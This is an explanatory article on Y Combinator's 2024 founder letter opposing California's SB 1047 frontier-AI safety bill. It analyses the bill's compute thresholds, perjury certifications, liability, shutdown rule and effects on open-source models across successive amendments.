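# Y Combinator's 2024 founder letter against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

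## What was the letter, and what bill was it written against?

In June 2024, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and more than 140 founders of AI startups wrote to the California State Assembly to oppose SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February. It would have made the developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and take precautions against those dangers. The signatories argued that the bill would hurt startups like theirs, although Wiener meant it for large laboratories.

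Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* first reported the letter on Friday 21 June. Y Combinator addressed it to two Assembly committee chairs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the privacy and consumer protection committee, which had approved the bill three days earlier, and Ash Kalra chaired the judiciary committee, where the bill was due next. A blog post, Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024), also names Wiener as an addressee.

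Y Combinator invests small sums in very young companies, coaches them for a few months and keeps a share of each. Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash all went through its program. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, was a prominent figure in San Francisco technology. Wiener, a Democrat, represented San Francisco in the State Senate, and his district included Y Combinator's offices. He told Politico that the dispute over the bill was among friends.

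Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, presented the letter as spontaneous. He told Politico that it was a grassroots letter that "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours", and the voice of "Little Tech", a name Y Combinator and its allies used for startups as opposed to the technology giants. Other coverage gives some reason to doubt this account. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* names Y Combinator as the author. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024), an October profile, describes orchestrating a California pressure campaign as part of Lowe's job. The two versions could both be true, since a policy office can draft a letter that founders then rush to sign, and two days is a plausible time for gathering 140 names in a network as close as Y Combinator's.

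According to Politico, about half of the startups that Y Combinator supported were by then working on AI. The bill applied to developers who spent more than $100 million on the computing for a single model, but the founders had other reasons to worry. A startup can build its product on a model that someone else has trained, including an open-source model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. If the bill made large developers reluctant to release such models, startups that relied on them would lose access. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a passage in which the signatories described open-source AI as critical to wider access to the technology. They also feared that loose drafting would bring ordinary software under the bill, and that AI talent would leave California.

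In public, at least, Y Combinator came late to the fight. Politico described the letter as its first public word on the subject. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told a longer story: he had released an outline of the bill in September 2023, had approached Y Combinator that year among the very first outside parties, and on 1 July 2024 was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. (The "a16z" of the title is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill alongside Y Combinator.)

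### Who signed

Reports on the letter give a figure of more than 140 signatories but differ on whether these were founders or companies. Politico reported more than 140 AI startup founders, ITPro over 140 companies, and From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, over 140 startups. These figures probably describe a single list of people who signed with the names of their firms. "More than 140 founders" is the safest wording because it comes from Politico, which had the letter first.

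ITPro described the signatories as firms in fields ranging from healthcare to finance. Neither ITPro nor Politico named any of them, so their coverage doesn't show whether any signatory was training models near the size the bill covered. The bill's definition of a covered model largely answers that question.

### Which models the bill covered

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets out the definition as the committee proposed to amend it. The definition covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (usually called FLOP, a standard measure of how much computing goes into a model) and that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The smallest computing cluster regulated by the bill, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would need nearly twelve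 days at full speed to reach the 10^26 threshold.

A company could also become the developer of a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on additional data, with at least 3×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative". Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. The original developer kept responsibilities for derivatives.

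Committee staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day had been trained with roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations that the bill set as its threshold. Wiener also wrote that no publicly released model had reached the threshold, so no signatory had a covered model on the market. To come close, a startup would have needed as much computing power as the leading laboratories, and neither Politico nor ITPro identified a signatory that had it.

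The danger that the bill addressed went by the name of "critical harm", and the bar was high:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting autonomously, where the conduct would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the requisite intent
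- other harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Under the bill, harm from information a model gave out did not count if people could find the same information in other public sources. Most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased decisions or fake images, were not nearly severe enough to count.

### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative the developer still controlled. It also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The protocol had to describe the tests supporting that assurance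 in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and state the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created.

Between training and release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make sure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. From 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The bill's strictest rule barred the developer from releasing the model or using it commercially if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But the state did not license models in advance, and the developer made the first judgement about the risk.

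The bill required developers to send the Frontier Model Division a certification of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model, and another every year while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual one and describe the critical harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient, and the checks supporting the certification. Both filings were under penalty of perjury, the crime of knowingly lying under oath or its legal equivalent, and this was the basis for the founders' warning about jail.

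Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Events such as the theft of a model's weights, a failure of its controls, or the model acting without a user's request counted if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could ask a court to stop a violation, order a full shutdown or deletion of the model, or award damages to people it had harmed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these remedies were available only after harm or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Since a newly trained covered model used more than $100 million of computing, the maximum penalty was at least about $10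 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would have barred retaliation against employees who reported violations. It would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener promoted as a way for startups and researchers to take part in developing large AI systems.

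### Which version the founders were answering

The text of the bill changed twice in June, which complicates any comparison between the letter and the law it attacked.

Resistance to SB 1047 hardened only after the Senate passed it on 21 May, by a vote of 32 to 1 according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that by 7 June AI entrepreneurs were stepping up a campaign to stop it in the Assembly. Wiener was already making concessions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists a new version on 5 June, and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes amendments from that round meant to reassure open-source developers about the shutdown rule.

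The larger revision came at the privacy committee's hearing on 18 June. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript, and the committee approved the bill by 8 votes to none. Y Combinator was not yet on the list of registered opponents. The amendments removed a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer certify before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities and avoid most of the bill's duties. They rewrote the shutdown rule to make clear that it excluded derivatives beyond the developer's control. They also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, let the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing thresholds from 2027, and placed the division under a five-member board with a seat for the open-source community. The new version went to print on 20 June, the day before Politico reported the letter.

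Lowe's 48 hours would therefore have begun around 19 June, after the hearing but before the new version of the bill was printed. The founders could still have read the new wording, because the committee had attached it to its analysis. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an a16z post dated 19 June, Midha (2024) still described developers having to certify their models before training began, but that step had existed only under the exemption the committee had just struck out.

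ITPro reported that the signatories of Y Combinator's letter expressed appreciation for the amendments so far, without specifying which. Their objections are a weak clue to which version of the bill the letter addressed. A separate coalition letter, which Adam Thierer posted at the R Street Institute, a think tank, and which Geek News Central reproduced in part, listed the limited duty exemption first among its objections. The passages of Y Combinator's letter that Wiener and the press quoted don't mention it. This is consistent with the drafters knowing that the exemption had been removed, but the features they did criticize (the certifications under penalty of perjury, the 10^26 threshold, and the shutdown capability) appear in both the old and new versions.

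The letter is most fairly judged against the version of the bill that came out of the 18 June hearing. That version was in print when the letter became public, and the founders were objecting to the bill "as it stands". The same version went to Kalra's committee, which approved the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July, with further amendments.

The founders objected to the bill on four grounds. They argued that liability for misuse should fall on the people who misuse a model, and that the perjury provision could send developers to jail. They thought a fixed computing threshold was a poor guide to the risks of future models, and that companies outside California would escape the burden. They warned that the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch", could act as a de facto ban on open-source AI. They also thought the wording was so vague that judges could apply it to everyday software.

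## Could the bill have sent founders to jail or made them pay for others' misuse?

The founders wanted the people who abuse a tool, not its makers, to answer for the harm. They went further in their complaint about perjury, writing that under the bill people who build AI "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener later quoted that sentence back at them.

The jail claim concerns perjury, a crime punishable by prison. A company that fails to take precautions required by statute usually faces a civil suit instead, which ends in a payment or a court order. Based on the bill's text, the jail claim is wrong. The claim about paying for other people's misuse is much closer to the truth, and Wiener's rebuttal of it also contained an error.

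### What an officer had to swear to

The June text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed it, required the developer of a covered model to file every year "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". A senior officer would have signed it on the developer's behalf. The bill defined a "developer" as whoever trains the model, normally a company, so the engineers who wrote the code would not ordinarily have had to certify anything.

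The annual certification mixed facts with judgments. How the officer had checked compliance was a matter of fact, since they had either read the test report or not. But the officer, like anyone else, could only estimate the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis of the arguments over the bill by the think tank Brookings, has the best short account of California's test for perjury. A defendant must have willfully stated that something was true while knowing that it was false. A jury would therefore ask what the officer knew when signing, and the model's later behavior would matter only as evidence. Perjury law also covers a good deal of ordinary paperwork. Wiener's examples were a driver's license application and a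 tax return.

Suppose a chief technology officer certifies a model, and six months later a criminal group uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

The group found a method that nobody at the company had thought of, so the certification turned out to be badly wrong. The officer had failed to anticipate misuse, which is exactly the situation the founders described. But if the officer had read and believed the test results, which showed the model giving attackers no useful help, the officer did not commit perjury, because they didn't know that anything in the certification was false.

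If the tests had shown the model writing working attack code, and the officer had seen the results but still certified that testing had found no such ability, that would be perjury. The crime was complete once the officer had signed and filed the statement, even if the attack had never happened. The attack only gives investigators a reason to go through the old test reports.

It is harder to say whether an officer could be convicted for leaving out a remote risk. Suppose a staff memo had put the chance of a grid attack at one in ten thousand, and the officer decided not to mention it. The clause covered only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause, so an officer who thought this one too remote would have believed the list was complete without it. To convict, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer thought the risk belonged on the list and hid it. An email asking staff to keep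 the memo quiet might be enough proof. The memo alone probably wouldn't be, though the officer could expect long questioning about it after such a disaster.

### The argument over perjury

Wiener answered in his letter of 1 July that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about how a model will perform don't qualify. An officer who believed the tests would therefore not have committed perjury.

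Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm conceded that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the precise test was willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. This correction changes little, because an officer who doesn't know that a statement is false lacks the knowledge that the firm's own definition requires.

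The firm had a stronger argument about what officers had to swear to. It said they would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out some dire consequence "regardless of likelihood". The word "reasonably" in the clause deals with the objection about likelihood, but a prosecutor and a jury would still be deciding after the disaster, with the memo in front of them, what had been reasonable. The firm expected lawyers to tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the filings less useful to the state. It cited research on financial disclosure in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume of disclosures passed a certain level. Overlong, less useful filings seem a likely outcome, and they are a reason to think the clause would have worked badly. That is a different objection from the founders' claim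 that the clause would put people in jail for an honest failure of foresight.

One of the firm's objections was out of date. The firm complained that developers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury before their products were commercially available. The June amendments had removed that requirement along with the limited duty exemption, and developers could wait until 30 days after release to submit their first certification. The amendments also deleted a provision that had protected a developer who made a good-faith error about the exemption, reported it promptly and stopped operating the model. Deleting it made little legal difference to the risk of perjury, because a good-faith error isn't perjury. Still, similar wording might have made the bill easier for a nervous founder to trust.

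Brookings also rejected the founders' claim. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is so hard to prove, and that the threat serves mostly to impress on people that they must tell the truth. But it reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company, which the definition of perjury doesn't rule out. Even an investigation that came to nothing would cost the company money and distract it from its work. That was a real drawback of the clause, but a much less serious one than jail for failing to foresee misuse.

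### Who could sue, and for what

Others shared the founders' view that developers shouldn't be held responsible when people misuse their products. The California Chamber of Commerce told the privacy committee that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, not with a developer who couldn't foresee or block every use. Andreessen Horowitz said that building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes.

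The bill did reject this principle. It required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harms that a model might cause or enable, and a model "enables" harm when somebody else uses it to do the harm. But it didn't make a developer pay whenever someone misused its model. The Attorney General had to show that the company had violated the bill, such as by not testing the model or by releasing it despite an unreasonable risk. A company that had met all of its duties owed nothing under the bill, even if someone still used its model to cause harm. The abuser remained as liable as before.

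Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under tort law, which compensates people for injuries. The usual claim would be negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Andreessen Horowitz replied that such liability was limited in practice. It argued that a contract between developer and user governs most software, and that California courts defer to the contract by barring negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair point about a business whose chatbot makes errors in its accounts, but it is much weaker for the harms in SB 1047. People injured by a weapon, or the owners of a wrecked power station, mostly have no contract with the developer, and their losses aren't purely economic.

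Wiener also called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what existing law already imposed. In one respect it was, because only the Attorney General, not an injured person, could sue for a breach of the bill's safety duties. From July, the bill also let the Labor Commissioner enforce its whistleblower rules. But the comparison is misleading because the new liability came on top of the old. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) makes its duties cumulative with those under other law.

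It also gave the state remedies that someone suing for negligence doesn't have. A court could order a developer to delete a model and impose the penalties of up to 10 and 30 percent. The committee's summary based these penalties on the whole cost of development except labor, but the bill as printed on 20 June used only the cost of computing power, a smaller base.

The 3 July version would also have voided any contract term by which a developer tried to shift its liability under the bill to the people using its products. A company therefore could not have written the founders' principle into its terms of service.

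### Did a catastrophe have to come first?

Wiener incorrectly told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to evaluate a model or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

The text in print on the day he wrote required harm or imminent danger for preventive orders, such as an injunction or the deletion of a model, but not for civil penalties. For violations from 2026 onwards, the Attorney General could have sought 10 percent of a model's computing cost from a company that had never written a safety protocol, even if the model had hurt nobody. Where the text did require harm, the threshold was far below a catastrophe. Bodily harm to one person, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety was enough.

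Two days after Wiener's letter, the California Legislature printed the 3 July version, which rearranged the enforcement section and did not make the penalty conditional on harm. Brookings is therefore right that, until the August amendments, the state could have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener's mistake is a little easier to understand given the committee's summary, which said that remedies were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat, then listed the penalties separately in the next sentence. Still, founders who relied on his letter would have misunderstood when the state could sue.

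### Were the standards too vague to follow?

A civil suit would have depended on a few vague terms, especially the "reasonable assurance" that a developer's protocol had to give against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The June text specified that reasonable assurance didn't mean certainty but didn't define it further, and it didn't define unreasonable risk at all. In negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable depends roughly on how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been and how hard it would have been to prevent. When the harm is mass casualties, even a small probability may be unreasonable. A developer could not have worked out from the text whether that meant one in a thousand or one in a million.

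Some critics overstated this requirement. Brookings collected claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that every possible use of a model was safe, which opponents at Caltech called virtually impossible. The bill's definition of reasonable assurance ruled out that reading. Many of the duties were also concrete. An auditor could check whether a company had written a protocol, run the tests in it and described them well enough for an outsider to repeat them.

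The bill was vague about the result all this work had to achieve. Andreessen Horowitz complained that no standard measures of AI safety existed for companies or auditors to use. The Frontier Model Division would have helped somewhat by issuing guidance and draft jury instructions for comparing a developer's protocol with those of its peers. But the first company sued would have had no earlier case on this standard to go by.

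The standard was hardest to meet for models that other people had altered. A developer had to give reasonable assurance about derivatives too, including copies that others had fine-tuned with nearly a third as much computing as the original training. Committee staff compared this allowance with a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 50 to 100 examples were enough to begin changing how its models behaved. They questioned whether the original developer could guarantee a model's safety across that whole range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Their analysis elsewhere calls the bill's requirements "not onerous", but this passage is the best support the founders had for their fear of answering for other people's conduct. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold starting in 2027.

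Because nobody could say exactly what made a risk unreasonable, the civil duty was hard to follow, but perjury would also have been harder to prove. A prosecutor would have had to show that an officer knew a risk was unreasonable.

### What changed in August

The online publication Tech Policy Press dates the main changes to 15 August, when the bill advanced to the Assembly floor. Lawmakers replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with a civil one. In the final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a senior officer signs a "statement of compliance" for the Attorney General, with no mention of perjury. According to Brookings, a lie in the statement would have brought the state's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. It doubted that the switch would matter much because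 perjury convictions are so rare.

The officer still had to address much the same points. But under the June text the officer had to give the nature and magnitude of the critical harms, while the final text required "an assessment" of them, which better describes what an officer could honestly provide.

The amended bill replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive. Brookings thought "reasonable assurance" had probably been the stricter standard, but "reasonable care" had hundreds of years of precedent behind it, so the change made the bill somewhat less rigorous but more legally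 certain. The bill still banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or "materially" enable a critical harm. The June text had only required a risk that it "can" cause or enable one, so a trivial contribution to someone else's attack would no longer have counted.

On enforcement, the conditions for the two main remedies changed places:

| Remedy | 20 June | 3 July | Final text |
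|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of up to 10 or 30 percent | No harm needed | No harm needed | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat |
| Injunction | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat | No harm needed |

Under the amended bill, if a company had trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol, the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to order the company to write one before anything went wrong. But the state could no longer have fined the company for the omission alone, unless the omission itself put the public in imminent danger. Brookings slightly overstated the change when it said the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. It attributed the change to a request from the AI developer Anthropic and thought it significantly weakened the bill's protection.

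## Would the bill have caught startups and shut down open-source AI?

The safety protocol, the certification and the penalties applied only to developers of covered models. They could harm a startup only if it became such a developer, or if they discouraged large companies from releasing the models that startups build on. The founders warned of both in their letter.

### A threshold measured in operations

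Wiener responded more gently to the founders' objection to a fixed threshold than to anything else in the letter, saying, "I can understand this concern." He defended the figure of 10^26 operations as a filter that spared models already on the market from the bill's requirements. Those models were all below the threshold, and developers had already tested them for highly hazardous capabilities. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure.

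The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that the 10^26 threshold could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, and the European Union had set its own threshold at that level. Alternatively, 10^26 models might prove harmless and seem small next to models a thousand times larger. The committee said this was why the bill let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027.

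Until 5 June, the bill also had a test based on what a model could do, which the California Legislature's text of that date shows struck out. The test covered any model whose developer could expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It followed capability more closely than the compute threshold did, but it would have been far worse for startups. Training methods improve, so a small company would eventually have matched the best models of 2024 for little money. The same amendment, made about two weeks before the letter, added the $100 million minimum. Together, these changes made the bill a cruder measure of risk but much safer for the people who signed the letter.

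### What the thresholds cost

The bill based a model's training cost on cloud computing prices, so a company that owned its chips would have had to count the price of renting them. The calculation excluded salaries and data.

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip performs 1.44×10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the run costs roughly $174 million. On the same assumptions, fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs roughly $52 million.

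| Rental price per chip-hour | 10^26 operations | 3×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.44 | $100 million | $30 million |
| $2.50 | $174 million | $52 million |
| $4.00 | $278 million | $83 million |

At $2.50 an hour, a company would have spent $100 million well before it reached 10^26 operations. Below $1.44 an hour, the dollar test would have been the harder one to meet. Some developers could have made it the harder test before prices fell that far by training at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. At $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations would then have cost about $87 million, too little for the bill to cover the model.

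The bill's $100 million minimum applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to a company's funding. Andreessen Horowitz called the minimum largely meaningless because many AI startups, including some it had invested in, had raised well over that amount to train models. But a startup could raise $300 million, spend it on staff and several medium-sized models, and stay far below the minimum on each one. A startup that spent $174 million on a single training run would have been a covered developer, however young or small it was. Wiener's unqualified statement that startups weren't covered was therefore a little too broad, though it was true of nearly all of them.

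The firm also predicted that progress in computing would soon bring many startups under the bill. It compared the thresholds to the 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would catch today's smartphones. Those controls measured only speed, whereas SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost, which rose with inflation and which the Frontier Model Division could not change. As computing got cheaper, a company would have to train a larger model to reach the $100 million minimum. The committee had the opposite worry, that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, only new legislation could bring them back under the bill.

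Developers could have told in advance, without much trouble, whether a model would qualify, though Andreessen Horowitz claimed otherwise. For most language models, the number of operations needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer chooses both quantities before booking tens of thousands of chips.

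### Changing somebody else's model

Startups were much more likely to adapt a large model than to train one. Under the bill, even large-scale fine-tuning would have made a company a developer only if the original model was covered. In June 2024 no released model was covered, so nobody could have become a developer by fine-tuning one, however much they spent.

Andreessen Horowitz overlooked the second condition when it counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. Google and Meta had trained those models from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied and the count should have started at zero.

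The firm claimed more broadly that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". It was right that covered model derivatives had no minimum size, so a startup that connected a covered model to its own app would have created one. But the duties concerning derivatives belonged to the developer, and the startup would not have been the developer because it had neither trained the original model nor fine-tuned it on a large scale. Brookings also concluded that the firm had misconstrued the bill's definition of a developer. Before the committee rewrote it, the definition was looser and covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but even then the bill exempted people building applications on models from elsewhere.

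The fine-tuning rule did have a weakness in that it set no minimum cost in dollars. This hardly mattered in 2024, because 3×10^25 operations cost around $52 million anyway. But from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the threshold of operations, and the committee had given it a reason to: 50 to 100 examples could begin to change an OpenAI model's behavior. Those examples came to about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the tokens used in GPT-4's original training, according to leaked figures.

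If the Division had taken that comparison seriously and cut the threshold drastically, a startup making modest changes to a covered model would have become a developer, with the full set of duties. The Division's updates had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and aim at the models posing the greatest risk, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to say that the bill put no guardrails on its decisions. But those conditions were protections for the public against dangerous models and did not protect small companies from regulation.

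In August the Legislature amended the bill to cover fine-tuning only above a minimum cost of $10 million, which regulators could not lower. This made no difference to anyone at 2024 prices, but it removed the one plausible way the bill might later have reached ordinary startups.

### Search engines and "pedestrian software"

According to the letter, the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm or any social media recommendation algorithm, and "courts could easily interpret SB 1047 to apply to even pedestrian software".

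Wiener replied that the bill did not use the term "frontier model", on which the founders had based this argument. His reply was careless, since the term appears in the name of the Frontier Model Division, but the term did not affect which models the bill covered.

The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, as any machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A search engine does that when it ranks pages, and so does a spam filter. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined and so might cover many ordinary tools.

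But meeting this definition created no duties on its own. The model also had to pass the tests of 10^26 operations and $100 million. That many operations would take about 25,000 chips running for four months, and no judge could have found that a spam filter used that much computing. The founders' argument works only for a recommendation algorithm trained at that scale. SB 1047 would have covered such an algorithm, because its definition of a covered model did not require the model to be general-purpose, but the owner would have been one of the largest technology companies rather than a startup.

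The letter warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. ITPro quotes the founders as saying that the terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like". This was unfair to the bill's test for model size, because few legal tests are as definite as a number of operations. The rules on use were a better example of vagueness. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, noted that the ban on models with unreasonable risks covered commercial and public use but did not mention private or nonprofit use. Companies using such models in-house couldn't tell whether the ban applied to them.

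The August amendments settled this by extending the ban to nearly every use except training, evaluation and legal compliance. They also created a new ambiguity. The bill's final text listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that definition left out the cheaply altered copies that most startups, and most attackers, would make. A developer might have argued that it had no duties concerning those copies, and a judge would have had to decide.

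### Could a company escape by leaving California?

The letter predicted a "massive incentive" to move AI development out of the state, because "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written". Wiener called this false, saying that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's data privacy laws do. A developer could avoid the bill only by leaving the California market.

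Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill contained no rule about doing business in California, and it was right about the wording. The California Legislature's 3 July text defines a developer as a "person" who trains a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentions doing business in the state, and the final text didn't add this to either one.

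It is less certain how a court would have ruled on this. The firm relied on a presumption that a state's laws stop at its borders, and cited a 2020 decision that California labor law didn't cover a nonresident's work in other states. By that reasoning, a company training a model in Texas could have argued that California had no power over its preparations for training. That argument would have been harder to make about offering the finished model to customers in Los Angeles. A court might have enforced the rules on release but not those on training. A laboratory that moved to Austin would have gained an argument to make in court, but much less freedom than the founders described.

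The firm also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states too heavily. That objection is much weaker if the bill applied only within California.

The firm cited industry figures as evidence that companies would leave. They ranked California ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023 and showed San Francisco and San Jose losing tech jobs, but they covered a period before Wiener introduced the bill. The firm's example of Apple and Meta was more relevant. Both had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of regulations there. A developer unhappy with SB 1047 might likewise have withheld a model from Californians, which would have hurt startups in the state even if no company left.

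### Which copies did a developer have to be able to stop?

The founders feared a "de facto ban" on open-source AI because of the bill's shutdown requirement. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot turn off their copies. If the bill had required developers to be able to do so, nobody could lawfully have released a covered model as open source.

The definition of a full shutdown changed several times:

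| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop |
|---|---|
| Before 5 June | All copies on machines held by "a person" |
| 5 June | Copies on machines held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for open licenses |
| 20 June | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled |
| Final text | Covered models and derivatives the developer controlled |

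The oldest wording did not clearly require developer control, because "a person" could be anybody, although Brookings describes the versions before 20 June as unambiguously requiring it. That wording helps explain why open-source developers were alarmed. The 5 June amendment mostly fixed the problem, but the California Chamber of Commerce found its language needlessly hard to interpret. The committee then simplified the language, but dropped the exception for open licenses and left a gap.

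The gap was in the second item of a three-part list, "a covered model". That item lacked the condition "controlled by a developer", which the list applied to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, even ones it didn't control. Courts often reason this way, assuming that drafters who include a condition in one item and omit it from another did so deliberately.

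The definition of a derivative provides a good answer. If Meta had released a covered model and a startup had downloaded it, the startup's unmodified copy would have been a derivative outside Meta's control. "A covered model" would then have meant only the original on Meta's own machines. If it had meant every copy, Meta would have had to be able to stop the startup's copy anyway, and the condition on derivatives would have been nearly pointless.

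The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" about the models they downloaded. Judges can consult such records of intent when a law is unclear, as Andreessen Horowitz itself acknowledged.

Wiener's reading would probably have won in court, but a company about to release a model that had cost it $174 million would want more certainty than that. Brookings treats this dispute as more ambiguous than the one over perjury. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, had claimed that the provision would kill open-source AI, and Brookings does not simply dismiss her claim as a misrepresentation.

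Andreessen Horowitz also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. This objection was weaker because the committee had reworded the definition so that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware. A company can turn off its own servers without putting secret code inside the model.

In August the Legislature added words limiting the shutdown duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer". After that change, it was no longer fair to call the duty a ban on open-source AI. The Legislature also required developers to consider, before a shutdown, whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

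### The pressure that liability put on open models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who make them. It gives up both powers when it releases the weights. Brookings cites an estimate that determined people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill's definition of post-training modifications included removing safeguards, and developers would have had to explain in their protocols how their testing assessed the risks from such modifications.

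If a covered model could have given real help to someone building a biological weapon, its developer might lawfully have sold access through its own servers, behind strong filters. It could hardly have released the weights, because anyone could have stripped out the filters and the remaining risk would almost certainly have been unreasonable. The bill would have effectively banned open release of such a model, so Wiener was wrong to say it did "nothing to stifle" open-source development. Developers of covered models without such abilities would have faced testing costs and some legal uncertainty. The bill would not have affected models below the threshold.

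It is hard to say how much of this pressure was new. Brookings points out that the effect matters only to the extent that existing negligence law didn't already require similar care.

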